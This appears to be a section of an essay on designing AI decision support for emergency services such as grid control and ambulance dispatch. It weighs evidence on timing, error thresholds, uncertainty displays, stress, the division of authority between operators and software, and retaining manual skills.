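### Time: help before the last moment to decide

Every action on a power grid has what Mussi and colleagues call a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself at 14:20 and a power plant needs 12 minutes to change its output, the operator must decide to use the plant by 14:08. A recommendation to use it at 14:10 is too late, however accurate it is. If rerouting the power takes one minute, the operator could still do that until 14:19.

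The National Academies suggest measuring how long an AI system takes to resolve its uncertainty about a situation, as a share of the time available, and want that share to be far below 1. If the software in this example starts at 14:00 and needs six minutes, it uses three-quarters of the time before 14:08 and leaves the operator two minutes.

A grid operator's screen could list the available actions with a countdown for each, and remove each action when its time runs out. The operator would see which choice was most urgent without querying the software. The case for this design is based on arithmetic rather than trials, and its usefulness depends on how accurately the software forecasts the deadlines.

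For ambulance crews, Hou and colleagues suggest that on the most serious calls the AI should only collect data and never show a prompt that someone has to evaluate. On other calls, it could fill in likely answers, and the crew would only need to correct the errors. This saves time but risks automation bias, because a wrong entry stays in the record unless someone notices it.

Experiments partly support providing help early. In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, about a third of the recommendations came too late to be used, but the experiment did not test whether earlier advice would have been good enough to help. Early advice can also go unused, as Copenhagen's alerts largely did.

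### Error costs: thresholds and worst cases

Hou and colleagues want accuracy above 99.9% for drug dosing, because a wrong dose can kill, but would accept somewhat less for report formatting, where errors hardly matter. To show with 95% confidence that a dose calculator meets the 99.9% standard, testers would need about 3,000 doses in a row without an error.

When errors are rare, many of a checking device's alerts can be false even if it is 99.9% accurate. Suppose crews prepare 10,000 doses, 10 of them wrong, and the device judges 99.9% of both right and wrong doses correctly. It will flag the 10 wrong doses and about 10 right ones, so about half of its alerts will be false. Most crews could probably accept that, but they should be told before they start using the device.

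Mussi and colleagues want guarantees of minimum performance in rare cases, such as power surges and equipment failures, because average accuracy mostly reflects ordinary conditions. The Ohio State experiment with nurses supports testing such cases separately. But nobody can list every rare case in advance, so it also helps to limit the harm a bad decision can do. Railway signalling, for example, is independent of any software that reschedules trains, so a bad plan can delay passengers but should not cause a collision.

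Dispatch software could apply the same reasoning by using different thresholds for different suggestions. It could flag a possible cardiac arrest on weak evidence, because the dispatcher can recall an ambulance, but require strong evidence before suggesting that a caller does not need one. The calculations of the consequences of errors support this design. The Copenhagen trial used a single threshold, so it can't show whether dispatchers would respond better to alerts with different thresholds.

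Designers should not count on high stakes to make people more careful with AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer to decide when more was at stake but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. The possible loss had only a weak effect on whether they relied on the AI appropriately. Reminding a dispatcher that a life depends on the next decision may therefore slow the decision without making bad advice easier to spot.

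### Uncertainty: showing the limits of the system

People can reject bad advice more easily if they can see what it is based on and how uncertain it is. The National Academies distinguish two ways to provide this information. A live display shows the system's current actions, its predictions and its confidence level. An explanation gives the reasons for a recommendation or action, usually afterwards.

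The committee cites a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which participants worked with a software agent whose display showed varying amounts of information about it. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display made participants 11% better at using its good advice and 12% better at rejecting its bad advice. Adding its uncertainty as well improved these further by 2% and 14%. Showing uncertainty thus mainly helped people reject bad advice, which is the harder part of overseeing a machine.

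According to the National Academies, Endsley and Kiris compared percentages, bars, rankings and categories as ways to show an AI system's confidence. The system's advice did not significantly improve decisions, and most of the formats slowed people down. Only the categories "high", "medium" and "low" made them slightly faster than no information. People also slow down considerably when several options have similar confidence, which may happen often in an ambiguous emergency. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge little evidence on how greater transparency affects response times, workload and situation awareness.

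One alternative is to show people the limits of what is safe and let them choose. In a helicopter route-planning experiment that the committee also cites, pilots given a single route tended to follow it even when a better one existed. They were more likely to choose the best route when the display showed the constraints and several possible routes.

A grid operator's display could combine these ideas. In normal conditions, it would show which switching actions keep every line within its limits, with confidence in three categories. If the voltage behaviour differed from anything in the training data, the display would replace its recommendation with a notice that conditions were outside its tested range, and show the age of each reading. One sepsis model already withholds its score in unfamiliar cases. However, a system may fail to detect that it has reached its limits, which the committee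 lists as a research problem. A separate, simple check on the incoming data would catch some of these cases.

### Stress: building on what crews already practise

Ambulance clinicians told Hou and colleagues that in a crisis people "fall to the level of training". A rehearsed sequence uses less working memory, which stress can impair, so the researchers want AI to reinforce the next step of a familiar protocol rather than propose something new. They also recommend spoken output and a display for the whole crew instead of separate alerts for each member.

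Neerincx and colleagues similarly advise teams to prepare "plays", a term borrowed from sports for agreed patterns of action, here shared by people and machines. For example, a dispatcher who suspects a cardiac arrest could start a play by pressing one key. The software would send the nearest ambulance, display the compression instructions and pass the address to the crew while the dispatcher kept talking to the caller.

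Plays have better experimental support than most of the proposals. The National Academies cite studies in which plays reduced operators' workload, even in situations they did not quite fit. Much of this research involved operators controlling several drones, so the benefit for dispatchers is extrapolated. The committee also warns that people who delegate whole sequences may become less aware of what is happening and miss the moment to intervene.

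The evidence for reminders of protocol steps is weaker, since they support the part of the simulated paramedics' work that stress harmed least.

Hou and colleagues also recommend alerting clinicians to overlooked details when tunnel vision is likely, but advise against prompts that need evaluation in the most serious calls. Tunnel vision is probably most common in those calls, so a system can follow both recommendations only if its alerts there require no judgement. "Oxygen is disconnected" might qualify, but "consider internal bleeding" would not.

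Another proposal is for the system to monitor the operator. Mussi and colleagues envisage assistants that estimate an operator's stress from physiological data and simplify the screen accordingly. Neerincx and colleagues also recommend monitoring stress and health, though they acknowledge that tracking workload can conflict with privacy. A screen that changes by itself during a crisis could also confuse the operator, so this idea needs testing in a simulator first.

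### Authority: deciding beforehand who decides

During an emergency, a team has little time to negotiate who does what. Neerincx and colleagues propose "work agreements" that set out in advance how much the machine may do alone and what it must report. They also want plans to specify when a person should supervise, step in or take over. The collision over Überlingen is strong evidence that unclear priorities can lead to deaths, but it does not show which arrangement suits a general-purpose AI system.

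A grid company could allow its software to connect shunt reactors without an operator's approval whenever the voltage stays above a set level for five seconds. The operator could suspend this permission beforehand, for example during maintenance. The software would announce each action and would need the operator's approval to cut off customers.

Teams also need a rule for changing how work is divided between the person and the machine. In adaptive automation the machine decides when to take on more of the work, and in adaptable automation the person decides. Comparisons generally favour leaving the decision to the person, who can then prepare for the change, but the National Academies call for more research because few such comparisons exist. An operator may also be too busy to hand over a task when help is most useful. Neerincx and colleagues cite significant efficiency gains from adapting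 the machine's role to urgency and complexity in a real command-and-control setting. A sensible compromise would normally let the operator choose and let the machine step in only under conditions the operator has agreed to.

In a flood or an earthquake, no single operator is in charge. Police, hospitals, companies and volunteers all act at once, and their roles change as the disaster develops. An agreement that names one decision-maker for each task will soon be out of date. Planners can still agree on which goal should prevail when two conflict, and on who may change that choice. For example, they can decide whether rescuers may share survivors' locations even if this reduces the survivors' privacy.

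None of the four lists ranks its principles. Some familiar advice on AI may also be impossible to follow in a disaster. For example, Shneiderman recommends systems whose actions are incremental and reversible, but ordering an evacuation or opening a floodgate can have irreversible effects.

### Recovery: rehearsing without the AI

An aid that works only with a good signal will fail in some of the places where crews most need it. Hou and colleagues therefore want protocol support, dose calculations and monitoring to run on the device and exchange data when a connection is available. They also want a notice naming any function that has stopped working, and a way to export the data so that the crew can continue by hand. Ordinary engineering and clinicians' experience of lost signals support these requirements, which need little psychological evidence.

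People also lose skills they rarely use. Mussi and colleagues warn that passive supervisors become less vigilant and more tired. The National Academies cite experiments in which periods of manual work kept people more engaged and helped them retain their skills. These experiments are good support for regular practice, but they do not show how much a dispatcher or grid operator needs.

Switching off the AI at random times would give little practice with rare events. A dispatcher who handled 12 cardiac arrests a year and worked without AI 5% of the time would handle one arrest without it every 20 months on average. A dispatch centre would do better to combine manual shifts with simulated arrests every month or two. In some simulations, the software could stop giving advice without warning, and in others it could give wrong advice, so that staff practised noticing both kinds of failure.

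### Four conflicts between the principles

**Deciding first or saving time.** Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice limits overreliance but takes longer, as Swaroop and colleagues found when they put participants in the alien-medicine experiment under time pressure. A service can limit the delay by asking for a first judgement only when waiting does no harm. A paramedic with 20 minutes on the scene can record a likely diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but a dispatcher who hears that a patient isn't breathing should see the AI's advice at once.

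A service that sometimes withholds advice to preserve skills should check how staff behave when the advice returns. Participants without timers who saw AI-before advice on only some of the puzzles copied more of the AI's errors than those who always saw it. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. They did not find a significant scarcity effect under time pressure, possibly because hurried people already relied heavily on the AI.

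The AI could also play a role other than recommender. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but led people to reject more good advice. One that only supplied analysis reduced both kinds of error when the AI performed poorly. When the AI performed well, a plain recommendation led to the least rejection of good advice. The best role depends on how accurate the system is, which may change during an emergency.

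A more sensitive detector can lead to fewer emergency responses if its false alarms make dispatchers ignore more alerts. Suppose lowering the threshold raises the number of emergencies flagged from 80 to 95 in every 100, but the share of alerts dispatchers act on falls from 90% to 50%. They would then respond to about 48 emergencies because of an alert, down from 72.

Graded alerts might avoid this. The system could interrupt the dispatcher for the 80 clear cases and only highlight a question to ask the caller for the other 15. If dispatchers heeded nine in ten of the first group and half of the second, they would respond to about 80 emergencies. This assumes that the highlighted questions do not make dispatchers less likely to heed the interruptions, which a service would have to test. Even with graded alerts, a poor detector may do more harm than good. The National Academies cite a study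 in which air traffic controllers did better alone than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft.

**Explaining or staying out of the way.** Neerincx and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could prompt people to question its output, and that this may be particularly valuable under time pressure. Hou and colleagues propose that the AI ask nothing in the most serious calls. Hurried people do accept more bad advice, so prompting them addresses a real problem, but it also gives them another task when they have the least attention to spare. Neerincx and colleagues report no results showing that such prompting helps under time pressure.

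The National Academies would keep long explanations for planning and debriefing, and use live displays during the event. They also mention researchers who doubt that people in demanding situations can review a live display, and would therefore teach them the system's limits beforehand. Another risk is that explanations can increase reliance on a system even when they contain no useful new information. A dispatcher could reasonably get one line during the call, such as "caller reports gasping", and a full explanation afterwards.

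**Automatic action and operator practice.** Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its overseers are to be ready when it fails. How much practice they lose depends on how much of their ordinary work the machine takes over. US fighter aircraft have a system that takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent. It has saved several lives, and it acts so rarely that pilots still do their normal flying, though the National Academies note that it may make them complacent about the danger. Software that balances a power grid all day protects against fewer sudden disasters and removes far more practice, so its operators need a stronger training programme.

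### How much authority to give the machine

Speed is the clearest reason to let a machine act alone. Sensors may detect an earthquake only seconds before the shaking arrives, which is too little time for anyone to approve each automatic response. Even with more time, a person's approval may add little. The National Academies report that people who receive wrong advice are 30% to 60% more likely to make an error than people who receive none, and conclude that people and machines do not check each other independently. If the machine is much more accurate than the reviewer, as in the diagnostic tests, a hurried reviewer may reject more right answers than wrong ones.

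Automatic rules can also make decisions more consistent. Some disaster relief schemes pay out when a forecast passes a set threshold, partly to keep political motives out of the decision. People still have power over the decision, however, because whoever sets the threshold has in effect made it in advance.

One reason to keep humans in control is that they are legally and morally accountable for what they do, and they can't fairly answer for a decision they had no real influence over. The National Academies add that people work better when they are engaged. In 2022, their committee also expected AI to remain inadequate on its own in many complex and novel situations, but AI has since become far more capable. A more lasting reason is that emergencies involve facts no sensor has recorded and choices between people's interests, such as which district should lose power first. An error in widely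 used software can also affect many control rooms on the same day, while operators are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

The case for letting a machine act on its own is stronger when the action must happen before a person could respond, the system can reliably measure the trigger, and testers have tried it on its worst cases. Connecting a reactor to lower a dangerous voltage is an example. There is more reason to leave a decision to people when they have time to think and the decision depends on values or on information from outside the system, as in choosing which patients should wait for an ambulance.

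For work in between, Mussi and colleagues propose making the person a "director" who gives goals to one or more AI agents and leaves the details to them. A grid operator might tell the agents to reduce the load in one region by 20% and then review their plan. This role is more active than watching a screen and should help people stay aware of the situation. But the proposal is supported only by argument, and a director who knows the goal but not the individual steps could still struggle to take over when an agent fails.

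An organisation could extend a machine's authority one task at a time, based on the machine's record. The National Academies suggest measuring an "over-promise rate", the share of relevant situations in which a system does less than its users were led to expect. If a grid assistant fell short in 40 of 500 such situations, its rate would be 8%. The supplier could lower the rate by improving the software or by promising less, and either would help operators judge more accurately when to rely on the assistant.
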